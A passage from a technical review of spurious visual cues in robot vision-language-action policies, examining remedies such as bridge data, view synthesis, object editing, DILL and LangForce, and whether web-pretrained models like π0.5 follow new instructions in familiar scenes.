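| Reaches for the can, but with the same error in aim in every trial | Poor spatial perception that resembles a wrong choice |
| Hovers or stays still | Unclear |

The third case could plausibly occur after a large camera movement. Heo and colleagues rotated the camera by up to 60°. If a policy interprets an image taken after a 60° rotation as though the camera had not moved, and the spoon lies 20 cm from the point the camera circles, the policy would aim 2 × 20 × sin(30°) = 20 cm away from the spoon. Another object might well be there, and an observer who saw the arm go to it might call the error a shortcut. Moving that object would distinguish the two explanations, because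 the arm would follow the object if the policy was targeting it but would go to the same, now empty spot if the policy was misjudging the spoon's position.

Poor spatial perception does not easily explain the coke-can failure. The arm found the can and picked it up, so the policy judged positions well enough in that scene, and all three policies had trained on many recordings from the RT-1 camera. Putting a spoon on a towel also requires further movements after the grasp. A misjudged position would change where the arm goes but would not remove those movements.

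The camera tests on LIBERO, by contrast, suggest that the policies did not use the camera as a task cue. The camera could not have predicted the task during LIBERO training, the scores on the Goal set show that the policies still used their instructions, and correcting the images restored most of the lost performance. But the reported scores only count successes, so they don't show how the robots failed in the other trials. The robots may have done the wrong task in a few of those trials, particularly in the Goal set, where the objects for all ten tasks are on the table.

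A graded score solves this problem only if it also records which task the robot attempted. Liao and colleagues scored 2,331 trials on a real robot on a continuous scale from complete failure to full success while varying the camera, the table height and the object's position. Such a scale can distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt, but a robot that completes a different task could receive the same low score as one that never moved, because it has made no progress on the instructed task.

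Liao and colleagues note that evaluations of robot policies usually use fewer than 15 trials per task. If a robot never does the wrong task in 15 independent trials, its true rate of wrong tasks could still be as high as 18% at the 95% confidence level, because a robot with that rate would get through 15 trials without a wrong task about one time in twenty. Ruling out a rate above 5% would take about 60 trials without a wrong task for each combination of scene and instruction.

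## Experiments that break the link between scene and task

If a spurious cue makes a policy do the wrong task, weakening the link between the cue and the task should make it do the right one. Several groups have tried this by recording new demonstrations, editing existing ones or changing how they train the policy. Each remedy also changes something else, such as the amount of data or the image quality. Better performance is good evidence that the cue caused the error only if these side effects could not have produced the improvement.

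### Adding a third object

In the real-arm test with two bags, Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on only 40 demonstrations. The arm put a tissue bag on a plate in 20 demonstrations filmed from the left, and a snack bag on the plate in 20 filmed from the right. Little else varied except for small shifts in the positions of the bags and plate. The researchers then swapped the pairings, asking for the snack bag with the left view and the tissue bag with the right view, and ran ten trials of each.

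The team then repeated the fine-tuning with two different additions to the data. One was recordings of a third object, filmed from both cameras, with the instruction to place paper in a basket. Xing and colleagues call such recordings bridge data because they connect sub-datasets that had nothing in common. (The term is unrelated to Bridge, the OXE sub-dataset.) The other addition was artificial images that showed each original demonstration from the opposite camera.

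| Fine-tuning data | Shortcut degree | Success in swapped tests |
|---|---|---|
| Two bags, one view each | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| The same, plus a third object filmed from both views | 0 | 0.75 |
| The same two bags, plus artificial images of the opposite view | 0.15 | 0.55 |

With 20 swapped trials per policy, success rose from 4 trials to 15 with the third object. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about once in a thousand such experiments. The gap between those 15 successes and the 11 with artificial views is small enough to be chance. The shortcut degree of 0 is also uncertain, because a policy that took the shortcut in 14% of trials would still have about a 5% chance of never taking it in 20 trials.

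Most of the gain came from the arm choosing the right bag more often rather than handling it better. Subtracting the success rate and the shortcut score from 1 gives roughly the share of trials in which the arm went for the right bag but failed. That share was 0.2 before the additions, 0.25 with the third object and 0.3 with the artificial views.

Even with the third object, the training data never showed the snack bag task from the left or the tissue bag task from the right, so the policy cannot have passed the swapped tests by copying a combination from training. It had to use the instruction, because the paper-and-basket recordings had added a second task to each view.

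The third object also brought more demonstrations and a third instruction, and either might have helped by itself. A useful control would be to film the paper-and-basket task from the left only, with the same number of recordings. The right-hand view would still reveal the task, so a policy that had only benefited from more data should improve in both swapped tests, while a policy that depends on the pairing should improve mainly in the test from the left.

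The swapped tests support the claim that the camera angle no longer determines which bag the arm fetches. Xing and colleagues go further and conclude that the policy learned viewpoint invariance, meaning that the angle no longer affects its actions. But the policy may well still use the angle to work out where the bag is, as it should.

### Artificial camera views

For the other addition, the team used ZeroNVS, a model that generates a new view of a scene from a single photograph. They converted every left-hand image to the right-hand view and vice versa, and kept the arm's recorded movements the same.

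This change leaves the tasks, instructions and movements the same, so new objects or words cannot explain the drop in shortcut degree from 0.6 to 0.15. But it adds artificial versions of the swapped combinations to the training data, which makes the swapped test less demanding than it was for the policy with the third object. Adding the third object worked without showing the policy those combinations, but it also added a task.

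It is unclear why some shortcut behaviour remained, but the artificial images may have introduced a new cue. In the enlarged dataset, genuine left-hand photographs always show the tissue bag task, and left-hand images from ZeroNVS always show the snack bag task. A policy could therefore still identify the task by combining the view with the presence or absence of blur and distortion from the generator, though neither is enough alone. A policy that learned this combination would go for the tissue bag whenever it received a genuine photograph from the left, as it would from a left-hand camera in a real trial. Passing the original photographs through the generator too would remove this cue, because all training images would then have similar flaws.

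### Swapping the objects in the picture

Xing and colleagues also changed which object appears in each scene. In one new sub-dataset, the left camera always showed a banana on a yellow tablecloth. In the other, the right camera always showed a watermelon with no cloth. Each had 20 demonstrations, with only its own fruit on the table. In tests, both fruits were on the table, and the policy was asked for the one that had not appeared in that setting.

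The editing takes three steps. First, a segmentation model finds the target object in the first frame of every recording and cuts it out, which gives a library of object images. The software then erases the target object from each frame and fills in the background. Finally, it pastes a different object from the library in its place and puts the original elsewhere in the scene as a distraction. Because the new object sits where the old one was, the recorded movement still leads the arm to the right place.

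Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0 for 2,500 steps with and without the edited recordings. Editing lowered the shortcut degree, which measures how often the arm went for the wrong object, from 0.8 to 0.25 on the real arm and from 1.0 to 0.68 on the recordings from SIMPLER. They report no success rates for either test because the editing was too rough for precise grasping.

A plausible explanation for the smaller effect in SIMPLER is that swapping objects changes what the arm reaches for but not what it does afterwards. An RT-1 recording of picking up a can becomes a recording of picking up another object, but never of putting that object on a towel. The type of movement therefore remains tied to the scene, as do the robot and the background.

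The editing changed the number of objects as well as the pairing. Each original fruit recording contained one object, so the policy never had to choose between two. The edited recordings contained two, as the tests did, so some of the improvement might come from practice at choosing. A simpler edit could have provided that practice by adding a second fruit to each scene without changing which one the arm should fetch. This objection does not apply to the two-bag experiment, where both bags were always present.

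### Painting in other robots

Robot arms can be cues too, and Ji and colleagues addressed this on a much larger scale by editing recordings from 16 OXE sub-datasets. Their software erases the original arm from the video, fills in the background, and pastes in a simulated arm of another type that follows the same gripper path.

Most laboratories did not record exactly where their cameras stood, so a simulated outline of the original arm has the right shape but may be in the wrong place. The software slides it until it best overlaps a learned outline, which is in the right place but inaccurate near the gripper, then discards stray pixels and merges the two. A small arm may also be unable to reach every point that a large one did. The software moves the base of the new arm until it can follow the path to within a centimetre, and drops recordings for which no base position works. It could not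 fit WidowX, the small arm used for Bridge, to most of the RT-1 and Language Table recordings.

The enlarged dataset covers nine robots and about 4.4 million trajectories. If every robot appears equally often in every sub-dataset, the arm's appearance gives no information about which laboratory made a recording, and so none about the task. The enlarged dataset comes close to this balance, except for the missing WidowX versions.

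Ji and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA and π0 on the enlarged data and tested them on four tasks with a real Franka arm, running ten trials per task with each of two grippers. Three of the tasks, such as putting a carrot on a plate, came from Bridge, and one was new. Average performance improved by 24% for OpenVLA and 45% for π0 compared with fine-tuning on the original Bridge recordings alone. The paper's summary describes these as gains on robot and gripper pairs that the policies had never seen. But the researchers had painted a Franka with its standard gripper into the training data, so only the other gripper, a modified one with coloured pads, was new. With that gripper, the best versions succeeded in 75% (OpenVLA) and 82% (π0) of trials.

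These results measure how well a skill carries over to a different arm. Ji and colleagues did not pair a robot with a task that training had associated with another robot, and they counted successes without recording which task the arm attempted. A policy trained on the black WidowX gripper might attempt the right task with a white Franka gripper but fail because it misjudges where the fingers are. In their simulations, each policy learned a single task from 200 demonstrations, so it had no other task to attempt, yet training with several painted-in robots still improved its success on unseen arms. That improvement must have come from something other than breaking a link between robot and task.

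The quality of the edited images mattered a good deal. Ji and colleagues also repainted the arms with a diffusion model instead of a simulator. Policies fine-tuned on these images did 27% to 30% worse than policies fine-tuned on the simulator's versions. The generated grippers were sometimes misaligned with the recorded pose, so the image did not match the action. Artificial data can therefore weaken a spurious cue while damaging the information a policy needs to move accurately.

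### Sampling the same recordings differently

Reweighting does not change the recordings. Re-Mix, the 2024 method that lowered the weight of the Kuka and cable-routing data, used distributionally robust optimisation, which aims for good results on the sub-datasets where a policy does worst, not only on average. According to Xing and colleagues, Re-Mix's results show how much the composition of the training data affects generalisation.

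Reweighting whole sub-datasets can do little about a perfect link between scene and task. In the drawer-and-cup example, sampling laboratory A nine times as often as laboratory B lowers the mutual information between camera side and task from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, but only because most recordings now show the drawer, which makes the task easier to guess without the camera side. The camera side still predicts the task perfectly, so a policy can still use it as a cue.

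Reweighting individual recordings can work when every combination of scene and task exists but some are rare. In the earlier pool, where 41% of recordings showed the drawer from the left and 9% showed it from the right, sampling the rare combinations about 4.6 times as often would make all four combinations equally common. The camera side would then carry no information about the task. Most of OXE lacks the rare combinations this requires, so Re-Mix's better results on OXE data probably come more from the quality or usefulness of the sub-datasets it favoured than from reducing shortcuts.

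### Training a policy to ignore the view

Collecting or editing data changes the link between cue and task, but a method can also leave the link in place and limit the policy's access to the cue. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called DILL.

DILL first trains two video encoders, networks that turn a short clip into a list of numbers. The task encoder learns to represent what happens in the clip, and the appearance encoder learns to represent how it looks. The training data is 157,661 robot recordings from simulators and the Bridge and RT-1 sub-datasets, with artificial changes to the camera view, background, lighting and image quality. The task encoder learns to match versions of the same clip that look different, while the appearance encoder learns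 to match different clips that have the same changes.

Both encoders train with a contrastive loss, which rewards an encoder for giving matching clips similar numbers and other clips different ones. For one clip it is

loss = −log [ exp(*s*⁺/τ) / Σₖ exp(*s*ₖ/τ) ],

where *s*⁺ is the similarity between the clip and its match, the sum runs over the match and all the other candidates, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss separates them. Take τ = 0.5 and three candidates, one of them the match. If the similarity is 0.9 for the match and 0.1 for each of the other two, the loss is 0.34. Now suppose that the task encoder sorts clips by camera angle, and the two wrong candidates share the clip's angle while the match does not. The similarities reverse, and the loss rises to 2.39. Training therefore pushes the task encoder away from sorting by angle. A further term discourages the two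 encoders from storing the same information, though Kim and colleagues note that it cannot guarantee full separation.

The policy is a VLA built on the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL. During training, it predicts the task encoder's description of the next few frames, and another loss term discourages its description of the current frame from matching the appearance encoder's output. The part that produces movements receives only these two descriptions. The encoders aren't needed after training.

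Kim and colleagues tested DILL on the LIBERO diagnostic that Xing and colleagues designed. Five tasks appeared in training only from angles between 10° and 25°, and five others only from angles between 55° and 70°.

| Version of the policy | Success on training pairings | Success in swapped tests | Shortcut degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain VLA | 68 | 0 | 73 |
| Plain VLA, also trained on the altered recordings | 82 | 2 | 69 |
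| Prediction of ordinary video features | 76 | 0 | 65 |
| Prediction of task features only | 60 | 44 | 6 |
| Appearance removed from the present frame, no prediction | 50 | 62 | 3 |
| Full DILL | 66 | 58 | 5 |

The most informative comparison is between two policies that used the same architecture and the same altered recordings, one predicting ordinary video features and the other only the task encoder's features. Changing the prediction target lowered the shortcut degree from 65% to 6%, so extra data or network capacity cannot account for the drop.

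The version without prediction had the lowest shortcut degree of all, so prediction was not needed to remove the shortcut. Prediction does seem to have helped the policy carry out tasks, since success on the training pairings was 50% without it and 66% with the full method.

Training on altered recordings barely helped the plain VLA (second row of the table), whereas Xing and colleagues reduced π0's shortcut with artificial views. The results probably differ because of which data were varied. Xing and colleagues added artificial views of the two bag tasks, which broke the link in their fine-tuning data. Kim and colleagues altered other recordings, and the LIBERO demonstrations that followed still paired every task with one side. Variety elsewhere in the training data does not appear to keep a policy from relying on a perfect link in the data for its final tasks.

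DILL succeeded with that link still in place, which shows that a correlation in the data does not force a policy to take the shortcut. Information about the camera also has to reach the part of the network that chooses the movement. Kim and colleagues tested whether it does by training linear classifiers to recognise the viewpoint, lighting or image noise from that part's inputs. The classifiers were right 64.4% of the time for the plain VLA and 25.4% for DILL, compared with 21.7% for guessing. Some of the information may remain in DILL, because a linear classifier can miss what a deeper network could extract.

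In an experiment on a real UR5e arm with 50 demonstrations per task, the training data paired instructions about red targets with the left camera and instructions about blue targets with the right. After the cameras were swapped, the plain VLA carried out the instruction in 29.7% of trials and acted on the wrong target in 47.2%. DILL carried it out in 80.2% and never acted on the wrong target, though its encoders were not trained further on images from this setup. A version that used the current frame's task features as its training target, instead of predicting the future, did about equally well at 83.3%.

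Removing information about appearance lowered success on the training pairings. DILL succeeded in 66% of trials on these pairings, compared with 82% for the plain VLA trained on the same altered recordings. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off and point out that a background pattern can be a spurious cue in one setting and part of the task in another.

DILL produced a policy that understands instructions poorly. On LIBERO-Plus it succeeded only 2.9% of the time in the tests that altered the instructions, while OpenVLA-OFT reached 70.5%. A policy can pass a swapped test by distinguishing the few sentences it trained on, yet fail when someone phrases the same request differently. Kim and colleagues describe this as a separate failure from the visual shortcut.

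### Rewarding actions that reveal the instruction

LangForce, the method that Lian and colleagues built on their analysis of image-only policies, tries to strengthen the role of the instruction. It starts from the ratio between two policies, one with access to the instruction ℓ and one with access only to the image *v*:

log [ π(*a* | *v*, ℓ) / *p*(*a* | *v*) ] = log *p*(ℓ | *a*, *v*) − log *p*(ℓ | *v*).

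The right-hand side measures how much easier it is to guess the instruction after watching the action *a* than from the image alone. Suppose the drawer and the cup are equally likely tasks in a scene. An arm that moves clearly toward the drawer raises the probability of the drawer instruction from one half to 1, so the log ratio is 1 bit. An arm that hovers between them leaves the probability at one half, so the log ratio is 0. Maximising the ratio should therefore favour movements that depend on the instruction.

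The earlier limit on what actions can add to the image also applies to LangForce, so even a perfect implementation would have nothing to reward in the drawer-and-cup data. LangForce can only use the ambiguity already in a dataset. As a more fundamental solution, Lian and colleagues recommend collecting more scenes in which several tasks are possible.

One network estimates both policies. It has 64 extra learned inputs, called action queries, and only their outputs are passed to the part that generates movements. Each input has access only to those before it. In the first pass, the queries come after the image and the instruction. In the second, they come between the image and the instruction, so they carry only visual information. Both passes are trained to predict the recorded action. An extra training term rewards the network when the instruction is easier to predict with the image-only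 queries than from the image alone. The robot uses only the first pass.

The extra term does not quite match the formula. The derivation requires the probability of the instruction given the image and the action, but the queries in the image-only pass have no access to the recorded action or the instruction, so they can only carry information from the image. Lian and colleagues also hold the second half of the difference fixed during training. The remaining term rewards predicting the instruction from the image, and it is not obvious why this should make a policy depend more on its instruction. The method may work for other reasons, such as the separate image-only pass absorbing part of what is predictable from the scene.

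To support their account, Lian and colleagues measured how poorly each model predicted the instruction from the image on LIBERO's Goal set. Converted to bits, the error was 12.3 per word or word fragment for the ordinary model and 13.7 for LangForce. They interpret the ordinary model's lower error as overconfidence about the task. But the Goal set has ten tasks, so a model that gave the ten instructions equal probability would have an error of only 3.3 bits for a whole sentence. Both models did far worse, which more likely means that neither predicts instructions well at all. The figures are weak evidence of how confident the models are about the task.

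The gains in success are clearer than the mechanism. On the four SimplerEnv tasks, average success rose from 55.2% to 66.5% over 480 trials per task set-up. (One passage of the paper gives 63.5% for LangForce, but its results tables agree on 66.5%.) Adding only the action queries gave 57.5%, so most of the gain came from the two-pass training. The improvement varied a lot between tasks:

| SimplerEnv task | Ordinary model | LangForce |
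|---|---|---|
| Spoon on towel | 87.5% | 89.6% |
| Carrot on plate | 50.0% | 63.8% |
| Green cube on yellow cube | 29.2% | 33.3% |
| Eggplant in basket | 54.2% | 79.2% |

In each of these scenes the image and the instruction match, so a policy could gain 25 points on the eggplant task by grasping better, without relying more on the instruction. A policy does need the instruction on LIBERO's Goal set, but the ordinary model already scored 97.4% there, which left little room for improvement, and LangForce scored 99.4%.

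Tests on a real Franka arm were better, because several coloured blocks lay on the table during training and the instruction had to identify the right one. After 100 demonstrations each for green, blue and yellow, LangForce placed the requested block in 25 of 30 trials and the ordinary model in 21. With a red block, a colour absent from the new demonstrations, the scores were 9 and 2. π0.5 scored 25 and 7 on the same tests, so LangForce had no clear advantage over a strong policy trained in the usual way. In another experiment with four vegetables, LangForce succeeded in 97 of 120 trials and the ordinary model in 71. Lian and colleagues did not report how often the arm picked up the wrong object in any of these tests. None of the tests paired a scene with a task that training had linked to a different scene.

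### From a few dozen demonstrations to a whole pool

Among these remedies, the bag experiments and the DILL ablations give the best evidence that a link between view and task causes the wrong behaviour. In both, researchers changed either the link or the policy's access to it and recorded which task the arm attempted. Object swapping is weaker evidence for this because it also added a second object to the scene. Repainted robots, reweighting and LangForce may have improved results partly by weakening shortcuts, but better aim or grasping could produce the same gains.

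All the positive results on shortcut degree come from small datasets in which the researchers had deliberately linked scene and task. Xing and colleagues state that they have not shown their editing methods to work on the full OXE collection, and they cite the computation required and image flaws as obstacles. The amount of computation depends heavily on the method. Ji and colleagues report repainting up to 75 clips a minute, and at that rate 4.4 million short clips would take about six weeks. A large project could manage that, but repainting only removes the robot as a cue.

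Bridge data is harder to scale because people have to record it. Suppose 27 laboratories each have nine tasks of their own and record one common task as often as each of the others. A view that identifies the laboratory would still provide 4.3 bits of information about the task, compared with 4.75 bits if the laboratories shared no tasks. In the bag experiment, the third object was a much larger share of a much smaller dataset. It is not yet known whether one shared task in ten would be enough to make a policy rely on its instruction.

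The coke-can failure would be a natural test of any of these methods on real pooled data. Kim and colleagues and Lian and colleagues both trained on recordings from Bridge and RT-1, the two sub-datasets involved. A researcher could put the spoon, the towel and the can on the table in an RT-1 scene, give their policies the spoon-and-towel instruction, and compare how often each picks up the can with and without the remedy. Neither group reports such a test.

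## Whether larger, web-pretrained models rely on these cues less

The remedies described so far repair the data or change the training method. The developers of the best-known policies have mostly started instead from a model that has already learned about objects and words from the web, and trained it on robot data that they control more closely than OXE. Such a policy might depend less on the scene and the camera when it chooses a task. Or the problem might only move to fine-tuning, because most users have to fine-tune a policy on a few tasks of their own before it works on their robot.

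### What web pretraining could add

The linear model of the drawer-and-cup data gives a reason to expect an improvement. A model that starts with a weight of 1 on the instruction never picks up the camera cue, while one that starts at 0 follows the camera when the camera difference is large. Real pretrained models probably lie in between. If the starting weight on the instruction is *w* and the camera starts at 0, training divides only the remaining error between the two cues. In a swapped test the model then predicts

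*w* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *d*²) / (1 + *d*²),

where *d* is again the size of the camera factor relative to the instruction. A positive result means that the model follows the instruction. For *d* = 5:

| Starting weight on the instruction | Prediction in the swapped test |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.92 |
| 0.3 | −0.35 |
| 0.5 | +0.04 |
| 0.8 | +0.62 |
| 1 | +1 |

The turning point is at 0.48, so pretraining protects this model only if it already follows instructions at least about half as strongly as it should before training on the paired data. The weight represents the link between a word and a movement, so knowing what a cup looks like is not enough.

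The company Physical Intelligence tried to strengthen that link by mixing its data. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a first training stage in which 97.6% of the examples came from sources other than mobile robots doing household tasks, including other robots and web data for captioning pictures, answering questions and locating objects. The same picture can come with several different questions, so the model has to use the words to answer, but this training produces text rather than movements.

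π0.5 also works in two steps. It first writes a short subtask, such as "pick up the plate", and then generates movements from the image and that subtask without using the original request. A shortcut could enter at either step. The policy might write the subtask that the room suggests, or write the right one and then move as the image suggests.

Physical Intelligence tested π0.5 in homes that were not in its training data, where it cleaned kitchens and bedrooms for 10 to 15 minutes at a time. A policy that could act only in rooms it had memorised would have failed there. But a policy could infer the task from dirty dishes beside a sink in any kitchen, so these trials do not show how much π0.5 relied on the instruction.

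Black and colleagues also removed the web data from the mixture. In one of their tests this made no significant difference, but the policy did significantly worse with objects it had not seen before. This fits the idea that web data supplies knowledge of objects that robot recordings lack. However, π0.5 starts from a vision-language model already trained on web data, so the experiment measured only the value of continuing to train on web examples alongside the robot data.

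The argument also rests on better control of the robot data. According to Xing and colleagues, π0.5's developers kept the tasks fixed, and Google DeepMind kept the environments and robots fixed for Gemini Robotics. Even if these models used little of OXE, they did not necessarily avoid pooled data. π0.5's mixture combines laboratory and home recordings from several kinds of robot, so a recording's source can still be identifiable from its images. The choice of data is also weak evidence about shortcuts, since developers may have preferred their own recordings for other reasons, such as quality.

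Physical Intelligence described a successor, π0.7, in 2026, but the tests below stop at π0.5.

### Scenes that do not give the task away

The most favourable results for web-pretrained models come from *MESA*, which uses a simulated benchmark where a policy needs the instruction to identify the task. Every demonstration and trial has its own arrangement of objects, and each scene contains several object-destination combinations that appear in training. Wilcox, Chang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven policies on 7,000 demonstrations of 70 tasks for a single arm, and on 6,833 demonstrations of 57 tasks for a pair of arms.

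Their software also detects when a policy completes one of the other tasks possible in the scene. If *S* is the share of trials in which the policy completed the instructed task and *D* the share in which it completed a different one, the language following rate is

*L* = *S* / (*S* + *D*).

On familiar one-armed tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 62.8% of trials. Its rate, the share of completed tasks that were the correct one, was 87.6%, so it completed a wrong task in about 9% of trials and no task in the remaining 28%. The table gives this rate, in percent, for five of the policies.

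| Policy | Training before the benchmark | One arm, familiar tasks | One arm, new object types | Two arms, familiar tasks | Two arms, new object types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | none | 18.9 | 12.1 | 34.9 | 15.7 |
| PG-FM | web | 80.0 | 32.6 | 84.6 | 30.1 |
| π0 | web, then robot data | 79.7 | 33.1 | 73.4 | 21.2 |
| π0.5 | web, then robot and web data together | 87.6 | 44.1 | 92.9 | 28.7 |
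| GR00T N1.6 | web and robot data, language model frozen | 71.4 | 42.5 | 87.7 | 55.6 |

When Diffusion Policy, which was trained from scratch, completed a task, it was usually the wrong one. With two arms, it completed the right task in 13% of familiar trials and, by the formula, a wrong one in about 24%. The policies built on web-pretrained models mostly did the right task. But Diffusion Policy also differs from them in size and design, so the gap cannot be attributed to web pretraining alone.

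Comparing PG-FM with π0 isolates the effect of robot data more cleanly. Both use the same architecture and the same web-pretrained model, PaliGemma, but only π0 was also trained on a large collection of robot data. With one arm, this extra training raised success on familiar tasks from 30.7% to 43.1% and left language following unchanged. With two arms, it made language following worse. π0 completed a wrong task in about 17% of familiar trials, compared with about 8% for PG-FM. In this benchmark, pretraining on pooled robot data improved π0's movements, at least with one arm, but did not make it rely more on its instructions.

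Every fine-tuned policy followed instructions much less well with new types of object. GR00T N1.6 held up best with two arms, and Wilcox and colleagues suggest that freezing its language model preserved knowledge that fine-tuning damages in the others. They also tested an agent built on GPT-6.1-Sol, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, which controlled the two arms through software commands. It was not trained on any of the demonstrations, so it could not have learned a link between scene and task from them. Its rate was 79.5% with new types of object, far above any fine-tuned policy, but only 73.2% on familiar tasks, where π0.5 reached 92.9%. However, the agent is a very different system from a VLA, and it had only 10 trials per task compared with 50 for the others.

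The quality of pretraining mattered more than the amount of fine-tuning data. π0.5 with 10 demonstrations per task consistently beat π0 with 100. Adding 10 demonstrations for each of 736 more tasks, with the number of training steps fixed, did not consistently improve either policy.

MESA is limited as evidence about spurious cues because its training scenes vary independently of the task, so the scene does not help a policy identify it. The results show that web-pretrained policies can use instructions when their fine-tuning data require it, but not whether they still would if the data offered an easier way to identify the task.

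Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026), in *RoboLab*, instead removed the overlap between training and test scenes. They tested policies that had been fine-tuned only on DROID's real recordings, using 120 tasks in new simulated scenes with ten trials each. π0.5 succeeded in 28.0% of trials, π0-FAST (a version of π0 that generates its movements as a sequence of codes) in 15.5%, GR00T N1.6 in 7.2%, π0 in 5.0% and a policy built directly on PaliGemma in 3.4%. Four of these policies had also appeared in an earlier real-world comparison, where they ranked in the same order.

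π0.5's success fell to 15.3% when the instructions were vague. The scenes and goals stayed the same, so a policy that took its task from the scene alone should have done equally well with either wording. π0.5 therefore used the words to some extent. What it did in its failed trials is less clear. Yang and colleagues show cases in which a robot grasped the wrong object, including one in which it put an orange in a bin before completing the task, but also cases in which the arm wandered without touching anything. Since the scenes were new, no wrong task was linked to them in training. RoboLab therefore tests whether a policy works without familiar cues and leaves open whether a familiar cue would override the instruction.

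### Asking for a different object

Three studies test that conflict directly by keeping a familiar scene and requesting something other than the task paired with it in fine-tuning. *Encoded but Not in Control* covers the widest range of policies, with two VLAs (π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7) and two world-action models (FastWAM and LingBot-VA), which learn to predict future video as well as actions.

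The simulated tests use LIBERO-Object, where the robot has to put an object in a basket. Each of the ten scenes contains six objects, and the training instructions for each scene always named the same one. The researchers changed only that name, for example from ketchup to milk, and kept the robot and objects in the same positions. The replacement was always visible, within reach and present in the training set. They recorded which object the arm made a committed attempt to reach and whether it finished the task. They repeated the test with the two VLAs on real robots in six scenes. All figures are percentages of trials.

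| Policy | Setting | Went for the original object | Went for the instructed object | Completed the original task | Completed the instructed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | simulation | 86.5 | 13.0 | 69.5 | 11.5 |
| π0.5 | real robot | 80.8 | 10.8 | 74.2 | 5.8 |
| GR00T N1.7 | simulation | 96.5 | 1.3 | 90.9 | 0.5 |
| GR00T N1.7 | real robot | 94.2 | 4.2 | 90.8 | 3.3 |
| FastWAM | simulation | 98.3 | 0.5 | 95.0 | 0.0 |
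| LingBot-VA | simulation | 96.3 | 1.8 | 84.4 | 1.3 |

These robots skilfully completed the wrong task, which is the pattern that distinguishes a shortcut from poor spatial perception. π0.5 followed the new instruction several times as often as the others, but it still went for the original object in more than four trials out of five.

The scene in these tests includes the original object, so the results do not show whether the policy recognised the room, the arrangement of the objects or just the ketchup. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) came closer to separating these possibilities with LIBERO-CF, a benchmark that gives new instructions in LIBERO scenes. Removing the object that training had paired with the scene raised π0.5's success at the new tasks from 24.4% to 54.4%, and the average over three policies from 20% to 40%.

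The higher score shows that π0.5 could do more than half of the new tasks. Its failures with the original object present therefore fit the definition of goal misgeneralization. Taking an object away also makes the table less crowded, so some of the gain may come from an easier scene. Removing a different object that no training task involved would have been a useful control.

LIBERO-CF's 50 tasks include picking up objects that were only in the background during fine-tuning and objects that were absent from it. Fang and colleagues used published versions of the policies already fine-tuned on LIBERO. They also ran the policies on the ordinary LIBERO tasks with the instruction removed.

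| Policy | Completed the new task | Completed the training task instead | Ordinary LIBERO tasks without an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% | 69.1% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% | 51.7% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% | 18.5% |

The policies that managed best without an instruction also most often did the training task when asked to do a different one. With only three policies this could be a coincidence, but it makes sense if both columns measure how strongly a policy associates each scene with one task.

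The table gives little support to the idea that a larger or newer model solves the problem. OpenVLA-OFT has about seven billion parameters, roughly twice as many as π0, and it almost never did the new task. π0.5 is newer than π0 and much better on most benchmarks, but it completed the new task only slightly more often and also did the old task more often. These models differ in many ways besides size and age, so the comparison cannot show that size makes the problem worse either.

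π0 lost most of its ability when the instruction disappeared, yet it was no better than π0.5 at obeying a new one. A policy can therefore depend on having an instruction without doing what it asks. An empty instruction is also an unusual input, and π0 may have failed partly because it had never received one.

In a third study, *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) varied the meaning of the instruction in four ways while keeping the table layout fixed, and found that π0.5 often did not follow the new instruction. After they added training data for the missing tasks, success rose from 0% to 90% when they trained on a single task, but it rose only to 28% when they trained on many tasks at once.

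A policy can learn one added task by learning one more sentence, but with many tasks in the same layout it has to connect each sentence with its own object and destination. The 28% is therefore a better measure of whether the policy learned to use instructions in general. It also suggests that the shortage of varied data is not the only problem, although a longer or larger training run might have done better.

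### What the models encode but do not use

*Encoded but Not in Control* presents several kinds of evidence that a new instruction still has some effect on a policy that goes for the wrong object. In the simplest test, the researchers replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, such as one about a lamp lying beside a shoe, and measured how often the policy still did the scene's usual task. π0.5's success fell from 98.2% to 64.9% on LIBERO-Object, and from 98.0% to 11.7% on the Goal set, where the scene does not identify the task. When they replaced only the nouns with random ones, success on LIBERO-Object stayed at 96.6%.

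Only the noun distinguishes the tasks in LIBERO-Object, yet changing it had almost no effect. The policy plausibly responds to the general form of a familiar request and infers the target object from the scene. This would explain why a strange sentence disrupts it but a normally phrased request with the wrong noun does not.

The researchers also averaged the internal numbers that π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 compute for the words of the instruction, then trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to identify the instructed object from those averages. The probe was almost always right, both before and after fine-tuning. Another probe identified the scene from the same averages nearly as well.

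This rules out one explanation, that fine-tuning erased the object's name from the model's representation of the instruction. It is weak evidence for anything more, because the probe examined the positions of the instruction's own words, which included the name from the start. A probe on the numbers that directly determine the movement would show more about where the name stops having an influence.

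The researchers estimated how much each kind of input contributes to the part of the network that generates movements. For π0.5, the instruction accounted for 25.6% to 27.9% on LIBERO, about 1.7% on RoboTwin 2.0 (a simulated benchmark for two arms) and 9.7% on the real robot. They call these contributions weak, but a quarter is a large share for an instruction of at most a few dozen tokens when the images supply hundreds. The share also doesn't reliably indicate how often the model follows instructions. It was nearly three times as high on LIBERO as on the real robot, but π0.5 went for the instructed object about equally rarely in both (13.0% and 10.8%).

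Fine-tuning did change how π0.5 represents instructions internally. The researchers plotted the model's activations on a two-dimensional map for 60 combinations, ten scenes with six requested objects each. Before fine-tuning, combinations with the same requested object lay close together regardless of scene. Afterwards, they were still grouped by object in the first layer, but by scene in the middle layers. In the last layers they were scattered, with some grouping by object left.

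To put numbers on this shift, they split the activity inside the network into 12 components and asked how much of each component's variation only the scene, or only the object, could explain:

*U*(scene) = *R*²(scene and object) − *R*²(object),

*U*(object) = *R*²(scene and object) − *R*²(scene),

where *R*² is the share of the variation that a simple model with those factors explains. Suppose scene and object together explain 90% of a component, the object alone 70% and the scene alone 20%. The object's own contribution is then 70 points and the scene's is 20. In every layer from the second onward, fine-tuning raised the scene's contribution and lowered the object's for all 12 components.

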